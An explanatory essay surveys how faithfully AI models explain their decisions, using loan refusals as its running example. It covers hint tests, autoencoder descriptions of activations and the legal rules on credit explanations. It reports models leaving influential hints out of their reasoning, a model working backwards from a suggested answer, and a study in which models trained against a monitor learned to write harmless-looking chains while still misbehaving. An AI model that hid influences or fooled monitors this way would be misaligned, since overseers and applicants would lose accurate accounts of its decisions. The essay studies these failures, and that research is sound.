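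Training doesn't close this gap by itself. Developers first train a model to predict text that people wrote, so it learns what loan officers typically say about refusals. They then reward it for outputs that people rate highly or for correct final answers. Suppose a developer rewards a model for correctly predicting which borrowers will default. A chain of thought that cites unstable employment earns the full reward if the prediction is right, even if the model relied on the borrower's postcode. If people rate the chains of thought instead, the reward measures whether they are plausible, because the raters can't see the model's calculation.

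Researchers have tried to train models to explain their reasoning faithfully. Barez and colleagues report that Tanneru and colleagues had only partial success when they penalised inconsistent reasoning, because the models often went back to plausible but unfaithful explanations on complex problems. Baker and colleagues found that models rewarded for chains of thought that satisfy a monitor can learn to write harmless-looking ones while still misbehaving.

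The step-by-step form of a chain of thought is also a problem, because a network does many calculations in parallel. To find the square root of 144, a model might simultaneously recall the answer, calculate it and match the problem to similar ones. Lanham and colleagues deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's chain, and the model still answered 12. Models also sometimes write down a wrong intermediate result, such as 16 for the longest side of a triangle, and later use the correct value of 13 without mentioning the change. Barez and colleagues caution that most of the evidence about parallel calculation comes from smaller models.

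By their definition, a faithful explanation identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how these work together to produce the output. A chain of thought doesn't have to describe every calculation to meet this definition.

### The hint test

To test whether a model's stated reasons leave out something that influenced its decision, researchers can add a factor to the input and see whether the model reports it. Suppose a language model approves a loan application. An analyst adds the sentence "The branch manager expects a refusal" and runs the model again. If the model now refuses the loan, the added sentence probably changed the decision, and the analyst checks whether the model's stated reasons mention the manager.

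Turpin and colleagues (2023) introduced the test. In one version, they reordered the options in multiple-choice questions so that the correct answer was always in the same position, such as B. Barez and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and that accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of tasks. The models' explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

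Later models trained to reason at length did better, but still not well. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) put suggested answers into prompts and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged them about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. In different tests, Chua and Evans (2025) measured 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which was not trained to reason at length.

A hint can also distort the reasons a model does give. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a derivation that ended in 4. The researchers traced its internal calculation and found that it had worked backwards from the hint, inventing an intermediate value that would lead to 4. A credit model that worked backwards from the manager's expectation might similarly search the application for faults.

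Mehta (2026), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, tested eleven models from different companies in December 2025. Mehta added hints to multiple-choice exam questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Some hints looked like hidden data marking an option as verified, and others said that a user who was usually correct had chosen that option. When told only to think step by step, the models mentioned the hint in 20.7% of 1,908 trials. The rate ranged from 2.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to 57.1% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, which took part in far fewer trials than the others. When Mehta told the models that their reasoning was being monitored, the average was 21.8%, an increase that could be due to chance.

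Mehta also told the models to look for hints and report them. The models mentioned the hint in every trial of the main experiment, but they also reported hints in 68.2% of trials that contained none. In a further test, this instruction lowered their accuracy from 43.6% to 27.7% and made them follow wrong hints more often. A bank therefore can't solve the problem just by adding "report anything that might influence you" to its prompt.

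The 20.7% figure includes trials in which the model ignored the hint and so had no influence to report, which means it does not show that models hid four out of five influences. Across the three main conditions, the models chose the hinted answer in 1,281 of 5,788 trials and failed to mention the hint in 382 of those, or about 30%. That figure probably understates how often models omit hints, because in a third of the trials Mehta had told them to report hints. Mehta also identified mentions by searching for words such as "notice" and "expert", without having people check the results.

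Mehta goes too far in concluding that the models deliberately kept quiet about the hint. When asked afterwards, they confirmed noticing it in 99.4% of the trials with ordinary instructions. But as Mehta acknowledges, asking about hints encourages a model to say yes, and such answers are weak evidence when they come from models that report hints where none exist.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, avoid the main problem with Mehta's figure by first testing whether the hint mattered. They gave eleven frontier models factual questions with a hint, which was a user's suggested answer, and told the models to end each response by naming any information they had relied on, or writing "none". They also asked each question four times without the hint. They classed the hint as influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the hint but at most once in the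 four attempts without it, and as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without the hint.

Nine of the eleven models disclosed only 1% to 31% of influential suggestions. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini disclosed 71%, but it also credited 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Zhou and colleagues combine the two results in a measure called balanced accuracy, which averages the share of influential suggestions that a model names and the share of non-influential ones that it leaves out. GPT-5 mini named 71% of the former and left out 35% of the latter, so it scored 0.53, when guessing would score 0.50. The best of the eleven scored 0.66.

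### Can a chain be faithful if it leaves out the hint?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that researchers who rely on the hint test mistake incomplete explanations for unfaithful ones. Suppose the manager's expectation made the credit model give more weight to the applicant's debts, and the debts then led to the refusal. A chain that mentioned only the debts would be true but incomplete.

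They tested three small open models with several kinds of hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. They counted only the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer. The hint test classed at least 80% of the chains as unfaithful in every setting. Zaman and Srivastava then put those chains through two other tests:

- **Removing the chain:** they replaced the chain with three dots. If the answer changed, the model had depended on the chain. This happened for more than 20% of the chains in many settings, and for 60% in one.
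- **Unlearning a step:** they altered the model's weights so that it unlearned one step of its reasoning, and checked whether its answer changed. For one of the three models, at least half of the chains they could test contained a step that mattered in this way.

They also generated 128 chains for each question and estimated the probability that at least one chain in a group would mention the hint. When the hint was the professor's opinion, this probability reached almost 90% for one model with groups of 16, but stayed below 50% for the other two. For hints in other forms, larger groups made little difference. Zaman and Srivastava conclude that many chains leave out the hint because a short text can't include everything.

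This last result helps an applicant less than it might seem, because the bank sends only one letter. If each chain had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, a group of 16 would still have about a 90% chance of including at least one that did.

Zaman and Srivastava establish that a chain of thought can affect the answer even if it doesn't mention the hint, and they report that it can pass on part of the hint's effect. But a text can affect an answer without describing how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after writing meaningless filler. In other experiments they cite, models trained on corrupted reasoning steps did about as well as models trained on correct ones.

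The disagreement is partly about the word "faithful". Barez and colleagues would call the chain of thought about debts unfaithful because it leaves out an important cause, while Zaman and Srivastava would call it incomplete. Either way, if the manager's expectation turned an approval into a refusal, the applicant needs to know that in order to contest the decision. A letter about debts would omit it, even if every sentence in the letter were true.

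The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful, and Barez and colleagues accept that a chain may be a necessary part of the calculation when a problem is too hard to solve without written steps. A credit decision may not be such a problem. The bank could find out by deleting or changing the stated reasons and checking whether the decision changes.

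### Researchers who rely on chains

Many researchers treat chains of thought as explanations without such checks. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mentioned chain-of-thought reasoning, and used GPT-4o to classify what each paper claimed about interpretability. In 21.7% of the papers, the method or a safety argument depended on the chain faithfully describing the model's calculation. For example, some researchers diagnosed a model's errors by reading its chain. Another 15.2% presented chains to people as explanations, but their main results did not depend on this. The share of papers that relied on faithful chains did not fall over the period.

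This reliance was more common in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems such as self-driving cars (14 of 37). In law and finance it appeared in 3 of 13 papers, a sample too small to show whether those fields differ from the rest. The overall percentage is an estimate because GPT-4o processed only excerpts from each paper, but people also checked the results in these three areas.

Reasoning text can help a monitor catch misconduct even if it reveals harmful plans only some of the time, but it can explain a decision only if it includes the factors that affected that decision.

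### Attributions and rationales side by side

A bank with both a feature attribution and a rationale for the same output might want to know which helps people understand the model better. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) compared the two types of explanation by how easy each makes it to predict what a model will do next.

Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions. Both questions in a pair were about the same short Wikipedia passage, and some had no answer in it. Three small open models answered all the questions. For each model, GPT-5-mini then saw the passage, the first question and the model's answer to it, and predicted the model's answer to the second question, once without an explanation of the first answer and once with one. They measured how much the explanation increased the share of predictions that exactly matched the model's real answer.

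They obtained the attributions with MExGen, a method that changes parts of the passage and measures the effect on the answer. They put the results into fixed sentences, for example that the model relied mainly on a certain sentence from the passage. In another version, GPT-4o-mini rewrote the results as fluent text without adding any information. For the rationales, they had each model either justify its answer afterwards or reason step by step before answering. The table gives the gains in percentage points.

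| Explanation given to the predictor | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution: the most influential sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution: that sentence and its key words | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Attribution: single words | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |
| Attribution: rewritten by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Rationale: written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Rationale: chain of thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |

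Chains of thought helped most, but explanations in the models' own words were not better in general. A justification written after the answer helped much less than a plain statement of the most influential sentence. Rewriting the attribution in fluent prose removed most of its value, which is a concern for any bank that plans to use a language model to turn its attributions into friendlier letters.

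Hong and Roth also gave the predictor one model's chain and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's chains improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the chains' value therefore seems to have come from the information they contained about the passage, not from anything particular to Llama. In one example, the follow-up question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. The chain included the fact that the passage mentioned only an Office of Western Medicine, which any careful reader could have noticed, and the predictor used this to predict correctly that the model would give no answer.

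Hong and Roth checked their results in two other ways. When DeepSeek-R1 predicted Llama's answers, chains again ranked first and influential sentences were again the best form of attribution. They also trained a smaller model to imitate each original model, with and without its explanations, and only the chains consistently improved the imitation.

These experiments measure prediction, not faithfulness, as Hong and Roth acknowledge. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that predicting a choice, giving a plausible reason for it and explaining it are different achievements, and that each needs its own evidence. The paper is about language models that account for *human* decisions, but the distinction is useful here too.

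The chain is therefore not a substitute for the attribution, even though it scored higher. MExGen selected its sentences by measuring how changing the passage affected the answer, but nobody had measured whether the statements in the chain affected the answer. The test also changed the question and kept the passage the same, whereas an applicant usually wants to know whether the bank would have answered the same question differently if the application had contained different facts.

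### Training a model to say what influenced it

The hint test can also supply training data. Zhou and colleagues' method, CREDIT, starts with a model's response to a question that comes with extra information, such as a user's suggestion. The response ends with a line stating what the model relied on. The researchers rerun the model without the information to find out whether it mattered. They then replace the last line with a correct one, leaving the reasoning and the answer unchanged, and fine-tune the model on the corrected responses. In their paper, "attribution" means naming a piece of information in the prompt, not identifying influential training data or scoring every input.

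The method worked well on four open models, which reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85 to 0.90 on users' suggestions. Before training, one of them, Qwen3-8B, had disclosed almost none of the influential suggestions. Afterwards it missed 14% of them and wrongly credited 14% of the suggestions that had made no difference. When the researchers trained it with the correct last lines shuffled among the examples, its score stayed at 0.50, so learning the format alone does not explain the improvement.

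A model could score fairly well by attributing its answer to the user's suggestion whenever the two agreed, which any observer could also do. Zhou and colleagues therefore looked separately at the answers that agreed with the suggestion, where this shortcut is no better than guessing. On those answers, Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

They trained the model to acknowledge influences in its reasoning instead. Its reasoning then scored 0.74, but its final answer stayed at 0.50. If a bank trained a model this way and sent applicants only the final answer, its staff might learn about an influence that the applicants were never told about.

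The improvement depends on which kinds of information the training covers. CREDIT's training covered users' suggestions, retrieved passages, the output of software tools, and answers from another AI system. Qwen3-8B's score also rose from 0.51 to 0.75 on labels attached to the question, a kind it had not seen in training. Its score on notes in the system prompt hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.63. This gap would matter to a bank, because a company that uses a language model normally puts its own instructions in the system prompt. Training on users' suggestions alone made the model worse at disclosing the influence of tools, with its score falling from 0.72 to 0.53.

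CREDIT can also lead a model to give two conflicting accounts. While reasoning, the models often drafted a statement about what they had relied on. The final line contradicted that draft in 2% of these cases before training and 26% after. An auditor who read both would need other evidence to know which to believe.

Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the trained models can observe their own workings. A model might learn which questions it tends to get wrong without help, and infer that it probably relied on the suggestion. If accurate, that inference would be good enough for a disclosure. But CREDIT has so far dealt mostly with short factual questions, where researchers can remove one piece of information and compare the answers. In a loan application, income, debts and employment may affect the result jointly, and removing one at a time can miss this.

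For high-stakes uses, Zhou and colleagues recommend reading the model's statements and also rerunning it, leaving out each piece of information in turn. The bank could do this for any refusal an applicant contests, and see directly whether the manager's expectation had changed the decision.

### Text made from a model's activations

Another approach is to generate text from a model's activations instead of asking the model for its reasons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this with two copies of the model being studied. The first copy turns an activation, which is a long list of numbers, into a short description in English. The second reconstructs the numbers from that description alone. The researchers train both copies together to make the reconstructed numbers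 as close as possible to the originals.

They measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ is the version recovered from the description, and h̄ is the average activation. ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers, and E is the average over many examples. A perfect recovery scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. Anthropic's autoencoders scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

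The descriptions have helped researchers find things that a model's own text left out. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 had to solve a sum using a software tool that researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had already worked out 491 and relied on that, and a separate method of tracing the calculation supported this. In another case, an early version of the model answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions repeatedly referred to Russian well before the reply began. This led the researchers to look for faulty training examples, and they found some that paired translated questions with untranslated answers.

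Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested the effect of editing descriptions. When Opus 4.6 was about to end a rhyme with "rabbit", they changed the description to refer to a mouse, converted it back into numbers and used these to adjust the model's activations. About half the time, the model then changed its rhyme to fit. This is evidence that the description had captured something that influenced the next line.

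But the descriptions also contain many false statements. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions against the text the model was reading and found that they were right about broad themes more often than about details. A description might correctly refer to Korean historical records but name a source that the text never mentioned. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that, for Opus 4.6, 64% of statements about themes were correct, compared with 28% of those about particular people or things and 24% of those about details. Researchers can check these statements against the text, but they have no such reference for statements about what the model believes or intends.

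Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training can reward inaccurate descriptions. In their hypothetical example, a description says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and shows the model deciding to soften bad news. The second copy might be able to recover the numbers from the words alone, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. Šekrst and Geld see the same problem in chains of thought. Developers reward these for leading to correct answers, which they can do even when they give an inaccurate account of the model's reasoning.

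An experiment on a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, supports them. Before the main training, developers show the two copies summaries that Claude has written of the text behind each activation. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, the researchers told Claude to write false summaries instead. The resulting autoencoder recovered the activations almost as well as a normal one, with an FVE of 0.68 against 0.70, although 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Even in the normal version, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during the main training. The training did remove some irrelevant material. When the researchers ended every summary with a demand for the destruction of Carthage, the demand soon disappeared from the descriptions.

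This was one small, older model, and the statements from Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6 are far more accurate. But that autoencoder has a lower FVE, 0.61, than the less accurate one for Qwen, so a good recovery score is poor evidence that a description is true.

Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural language autoencoders*, has a section headed "Understanding what Claude thinks but doesn't say", which suggests a more direct view of the model's thoughts than the evidence supports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are more careful, using the descriptions to form hypotheses, giving more weight to recurring themes, and testing the hypotheses by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that such tests are hardest for the questions developers most want answered, such as whether a model is hiding its goals, because nobody has an independent record of those goals.

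A bank would often be in an easier position. If descriptions of its credit model's activations repeatedly identified a rejected applicant as foreign, the bank could change the details that suggested this and run the model again. If the score rose, the bank would have evidence of discrimination that might be missing from the model's own rationale. If the score stayed the same, nationality probably did not cause the refusal, even if the descriptions were correct and the model had detected it.

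## Has the confusion produced requirements that do not match the evidence supplied?

A bank that edits a refused application and reruns its model has evidence of what caused the refusal, but the rule it must follow may not require that evidence, or may let the bank send something easier to produce. There is a mismatch when a rule requires one of the seven kinds of answer and organisations commonly supply another. The seven are documentation, logs, the inputs that mattered, the training data that mattered, counterfactuals, the model's own stated reasons and the computation inside the model.

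Suppose a regulator asks where a bank got the loan records that trained its model. The bank puts the question to the model and forwards the answer. The regulator wanted data provenance but received a self-generated rationale. A single bank that does this is careless, but if many banks do it and regulators accept the result, the requirement is probably at fault too.

A mismatch can have three causes. The wording may be ambiguous, so that a regulator asks for "transparency" and the bank honestly thinks a manual is enough. The wording may be clear but the methods too weak. For example, a bank with a large neural network can't reliably find out, at a reasonable cost, which past borrowers' records lowered a score. Or lawmakers may have left the requirement open on purpose for courts or standards bodies to settle, and until they do, the bank can choose the reading that suits it.

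### Requirements that accept the wrong answer

OWASP's 2025 draft accepted a confidence score where users needed reasons, and the best explanation is loose wording. Weak explanation methods were not the cause, since OWASP told some developers in the same section to log feature attributions. Nothing suggests that OWASP meant a confidence score to count as a reason.

NIST's advice to communicate why a model made a prediction is also loosely worded, but weak methods contribute to the mismatch too. NIST itself had called the problem an open area of research in 2021. ETSI's standard creates no mismatch, because it mostly requires records and a bank would supply them.

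These examples show what an organisation could get away with, but they are not evidence that any bank has sent an applicant a confidence score instead of a reason.

### A general answer to a particular question

Courts have accepted descriptions of a whole system as explanations of individual decisions. Górski reports that before the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal required a company to disclose only aggregate weights, which describe how a system treats everyone. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar view in one case. But a bank's model might give income half the weight overall and still reject a particular applicant because of their credit history. Telling that applicant how much weight income carries would be accurate but would explain little about the refusal.

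The ambiguity of the GDPR's phrase "the logic involved" best explains these rulings. The phrase can mean the general logic of the system, and the courts read it that way. A lack of methods is a weaker explanation, because methods for explaining single decisions already existed. The legislators had also left room for the courts' reading by putting the right to an explanation in a recital rather than an article. The Advocate General in the SCHUFA case wanted people to receive both the general weights and the reasons for their own result, and the Court of Justice has since required companies to explain what they actually did with a person's data.

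Official guidance had not prevented the problem. Before the GDPR took effect, the Article 29 Working Party, a group of the EU's data protection authorities, advised companies to tell people which categories of data they use, why those data are relevant, how they build any profile of the person, and how they use that profile in the decision. A bank could cover most of this in one document for all applicants. The Working Party also expected a lender that relies on a credit score to be able to explain the score and its "rationale". The Working Party meant the lender's reasoning, but a bank that uses a language model could now take "rationale" to mean whatever the model writes about itself.

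In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) asked legal experts what they thought of XAI explanations under the GDPR. They invented a case in which a bank's automated system decides on credit applications, and showed the experts several kinds of explanation, including a SHAP chart and a contrastive explanation, which points to a similar applicant who got a different result. Nine people completed a questionnaire, and the researchers interviewed six legal professionals. They analysed the answers using grounded theory, in which researchers build categories from what people say rather than start with a hypothesis.

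The experts found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information. State and colleagues could not conclude that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Whether the experts thought an explanation complied depended closely on whether it would help the applicant use their rights, such as contesting the refusal. The Court of Justice applied much the same test a month after the study appeared.

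The sample was very small, and the researchers chose people who already worked on AI and law. Applicants might want something different from what these participants wanted. Still, a SHAP chart that puzzles a specialist lawyer is unlikely to help an applicant with no training in AI or law.

The study gives some support to all three causes. The methods did not provide some of the information the experts wanted. The law was also ambiguous, since neither the GDPR nor the Working Party's guidance specified the content or form of an explanation. France and Hungary resolved part of this ambiguity by writing an explicit right to an explanation into national law.

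### Górski's "regulatory fiction"

Górski argues that technical explanations in credit scoring create a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules but consumers gain nothing. In Górski's account, the technical term "explanation" arose from the needs of developers, whereas consumers need knowledge they can act on. Neither the raw output of an XAI method nor a statement that the bank used AI gives them that knowledge.

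The wording of the Consumer Credit Directive gives lenders a lot of discretion over how to answer a request for an explanation. Górski lists what a lender might send: a notice that it used an AI system, an overview of how the system fits into its procedures, the data it fed in, the general or individual effect of those data, the name of the algorithm, or the complete formulas. These range from almost no information to far more than most applicants could read.

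Górski's evidence comes from legal analysis, earlier studies and experience of building explainable systems. In one of the studies, lawyers saw passages in which software had highlighted the fragments that mattered most to its classification. The lawyers were used to facts and chains of argument, and did not know how to interpret the highlights. Tax lawyers had similar trouble in another study. Research on banks found that they use the interpretability of simple models mainly to improve the models, not to inform customers.

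This is good evidence that XAI output suits developers better than consumers. It is weaker evidence of a fiction, because the research did not compare lenders' letters with the legal requirements or check whether supervisors accept the letters.

Górski's remedy is to require a justification, which would combine the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that connects them. Judges already have to give legal reasons for their rulings, and nobody expects them to describe the brain activity involved. But a justification is not one of the seven kinds of answer, so a bank could supply exactly the evidence required and still fall short of Górski's standard. The complaint is therefore partly that the law, as many people read it, requires too little.

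The remedy could also create another mismatch. Górski suggests that a language model could write the justification from the applicant's file and the output of an XAI method, supported by a set of logical rules, but warns that such models invent facts. Unless the model receives the right factors, as it did in Geng and colleagues' more successful tests, the bank may replace a chart that nobody understands with a readable but inaccurate letter.

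### Scoring XAI methods against the AI Act

Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, tried to measure how well existing explanation methods fit the law. They selected ten methods from the more than 100 covered in 30 surveys. Each works with any type of model and is cited in at least ten of the surveys. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on seven properties, such as whether it names only inputs that matter and whether it gives similar explanations for similar cases. ChatGPT produced the first ratings, and the researchers changed every one after reading the literature.

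The team's legal expert then decided which properties each part of the Act requires. For Article 86, these were faithfulness, robustness and brevity. Each property's score is a weighted average of its ratings, divided by five, and the overall score is the average of the three. For example, the counterfactual method DiCE got 1 for stability and 4 for resistance to manipulation. The team gave resistance to manipulation half weight under Article 86, so DiCE's robustness score is (1 × 1 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 1.5 = 2 out of 5, or 0.40. The table applies this formula to four of the methods.

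| Method | What it produces | Robustness | Faithfulness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Feature attributions | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | A short if-then rule | 0.33 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| DiCE | Counterfactuals | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| LIME | Feature attributions | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

SHAP also ranked first for Articles 13 and 14 (0.84) and for Article 11 (0.76). The rankings stayed the same when the researchers changed the legal weights by up to 0.2. The researchers did not run a similar test for errors in their ratings of the methods.

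Sovrano and colleagues stress that a high score does not prove compliance and that the ratings only compare these ten methods with each other. The scale also inflates the weakest methods' scores, because a method with the lowest rating on everything would still score 0.2.

SHAP's perfect score for faithfulness deserves particular caution because the researchers gave it for exact SHAP values and acknowledge that estimates can be less faithful. Merrick and Taly's hiring example also showed that SHAP as first defined can give credit to an input the model never uses. Article 86 requires "clear and meaningful" explanations, but the researchers used brevity as a stand-in for part of that requirement, and nobody asked applicants whether they understood the explanations. The researchers do suggest presenting SHAP's findings to the public as simple rules or counterfactuals.

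The result for Article 11 could lead to a mismatch, because a supplier that looked only at the ranking might fill its file with SHAP charts. SHAP can't supply the record of training data and design choices that the article requires. The researchers say XAI has to work alongside data governance and documentation.

DiCE's low rating for stability matters because the Court of Justice suggested that a counterfactual might be a sufficient explanation under the GDPR. Running DiCE twice on the same refused application can produce two different sets of suggested changes, and the bank has to choose which to send, even though both may be correct.

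In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024) looked at more areas of law, including company directors' duties, data protection, and product safety and liability. They concluded that each area needs explanations with different properties, and that current methods do not fully meet those needs. The biggest gaps were in the correctness of explanations and in estimates of how much confidence they deserve, and better wording in a statute would not close them.

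An explanation of which training records influenced a decision can easily turn into a description of similar cases. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* describes explanations that identify influential training records, and illustrates them with a letter telling an applicant that the bank refused the loan because similar past applicants had defaulted. A bank could write that letter after an ordinary database search for similar borrowers, without measuring whether their records affected the score.

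### When the bank benefits from a poor explanation

Ambiguous words and weak methods could mislead a bank that wants to explain its decisions honestly, but Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, consider a bank that does not want to be honest. They call a situation cooperative if everyone involved wants the same thing, as when developers look for faults in their own model. The situation is adversarial when a bank refuses a loan, because the applicant may use the explanation to challenge the decision and the bank would prefer an explanation that nobody can challenge.

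The bank would not have to lie. A complicated model has no single correct explanation, so the bank can choose among several defensible ones. Bordt and colleagues identify four choices that affect the result, and demonstrate them on small public datasets:

- **The method and its settings.** Four methods gave markedly different accounts of one model's prediction about the same person's income. On a German credit dataset with 20 inputs, a typical black-box model had more than 100 different counterfactuals for each applicant.
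- **The model.** The researchers trained two models to predict the progression of diabetes, and the two agreed on 94% of cases. Their SHAP explanations could still differ for a patient about whom they agreed. In the credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model and a typical applicant also worked for another model.
- **The reference data.** In an invented example with two groups of people, changing the comparison group moved almost all the credit from one input to the other.

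The researchers count the method and its settings as two separate choices. All four choices are ordinary parts of building and explaining a model, so an outsider would struggle to show that the bank made them in bad faith.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained two models on measurements of breast tumours. The model trained on the correct diagnoses was right 96% of the time, and the one trained on random diagnoses was right 36% of the time. The SHAP explanations of the two were hard to tell apart, so a plausible chart is not even good evidence that a model has learned anything.

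An independent examiner could check the bank's explanations by sending the model test applications. But Bordt and colleagues argue that an examiner with that much access does not need the explanations and should test the model directly for discrimination. If society is unwilling to give the bank any discretion, they think the only option is to forbid black boxes in favour of interpretable or otherwise constrained models. However, they know of no research on how well interpretable models resist manipulation.

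This argument is strong for regulators but weaker for applicants, who cannot send a bank thousands of test applications. An explanation may be their only clue that something is worth investigating. The argument also applies more to attributions than to counterfactuals, because rerunning the model can show whether a counterfactual is true. The experiments show that a bank could mislead people in these ways, but not that any bank has done so.

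Bordt and colleagues, writing about a draft of the AI Act, asked legislators to clarify whether explainability was a separate duty or part of transparency. The final Act added a right to explanation in Article 86 but does not define either term. Legislators may have wanted to leave the details to standards bodies, or they may have failed to agree, and the text alone does not show which.

In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in an Adversarial Context* (2025), Germany's BSI reached a similar view of the methods. It accepts that XAI helps researchers make discoveries and companies improve their models, but calls secure and reliable use of XAI "questionable" in digital consumer protection and in assessment procedures, where someone checks an AI product against requirements. According to Silicon Saxony's *BSI* (2025), a summary by a German technology network, the problems include methods that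 disagree with each other and explanations that people can manipulate.

BSI wanted the paper to reach experts on the committees working out how to apply the AI Act. If those committees let a supplier prove that its loan model is fair by submitting SHAP charts, the supplier would choose the evidence used to judge it. This problem would come from weak methods and opposed interests, so a better definition of "explainable" would not solve it.

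### American refusal letters

American law is much clearer about which kind of explanation it requires. Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice with the "principal reasons". Regulation B, which implements the law, also applies this to some unfavourable changes to existing credit. Under the official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors the lender "actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason.

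The lender must name the factors that counted against the applicant, but does not have to describe how or why they did. A confidence score, a manual or a letter naming a factor the model never used would not meet this requirement.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the US regulator for consumer credit, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 confirming that lenders must give accurate reasons even when they use complex algorithms. It withdrew them in 2025 along with much of its other guidance. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) points out that the withdrawal did not change the statute or the official interpretation of Regulation B. A final rule in April 2026 removed the regulation's "effects test" but kept the duty to send notices and the ban on treating applicants differently because of a protected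 characteristic.

The rule's official interpretation requires no particular method for choosing the principal reasons, but gives two examples. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for all applicants, or furthest below the average for those who only just passed. Suppose an applicant gets 5 points for credit history and 8 for debts. All applicants average 12 and 10, while those who only just passed average 6 and 13. The main reason is credit history under the first method and debts under the second.

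Shanklin and colleagues show that tests of faithfulness can give conflicting results even when everyone wants an accurate explanation. For example, a model might give applicants a 90% chance of defaulting if they have arrears, high debts or both, and a 10% chance otherwise. One applicant has both problems, but the explanation names only the arrears. The sufficiency test keeps the arrears and replaces everything else with harmless values. The prediction stays at 90%, so the explanation gets a perfect score. The comprehensiveness test removes the arrears and keeps everything else. The prediction still stays at 90% because of the debts, so the explanation fails.

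The sufficiency test checks whether arrears alone would have led to the prediction, and the comprehensiveness test checks whether the prediction depended on them. The sentence "your arrears were the reason" could mean either. Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight existing tests in a common form and found that they differ in which altered applications they compare, what result counts in the explanation's favour, and how they combine the results. They conclude that "faithful" has a shared core meaning that leaves these choices open, and that people should make them according to what the explanation is for.

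Their main example is a procedure that researchers at the American bank Wells Fargo proposed for writing notices. The procedure uses a type of Shapley value to compare the applicant with an approved reference applicant, and names the factors with the largest shares. In Shanklin and colleagues' illustration, a short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the applicant's risk, but only when they occur together. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5.

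| Factor | Shapley share | Fall in risk if only this factor changes |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| Heavy use of available credit | 2 | 4 |
| Missed payments | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit enquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and credit enquiries, but the applicant would gain more by reducing their use of credit than by fixing either of those. If the lender had recorded the applicant's credit use wrongly, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

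Ranking factors by the last column would not always work either. If a penalty applies when either of two problems is present, and an applicant has both, removing one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a replacement rule, but they argue that the reference applicant should be close to the approval threshold, because the notice has to explain why the rejected applicant fell short. The Wells Fargo researchers used a more favourable profile in their illustration, although their procedure allows other choices.

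The paper analyses a published proposal, which Wells Fargo later sought to patent, rather than notices the bank sent, so it cannot show how often real notices mislead people. But it separates the causes well. The American rule specifies the kind of answer lenders must give, and the Wells Fargo procedure produces that kind, so there is no mismatch as defined here. The remaining dispute, over which inputs should be called "principal", comes from a choice the rule leaves to lenders.

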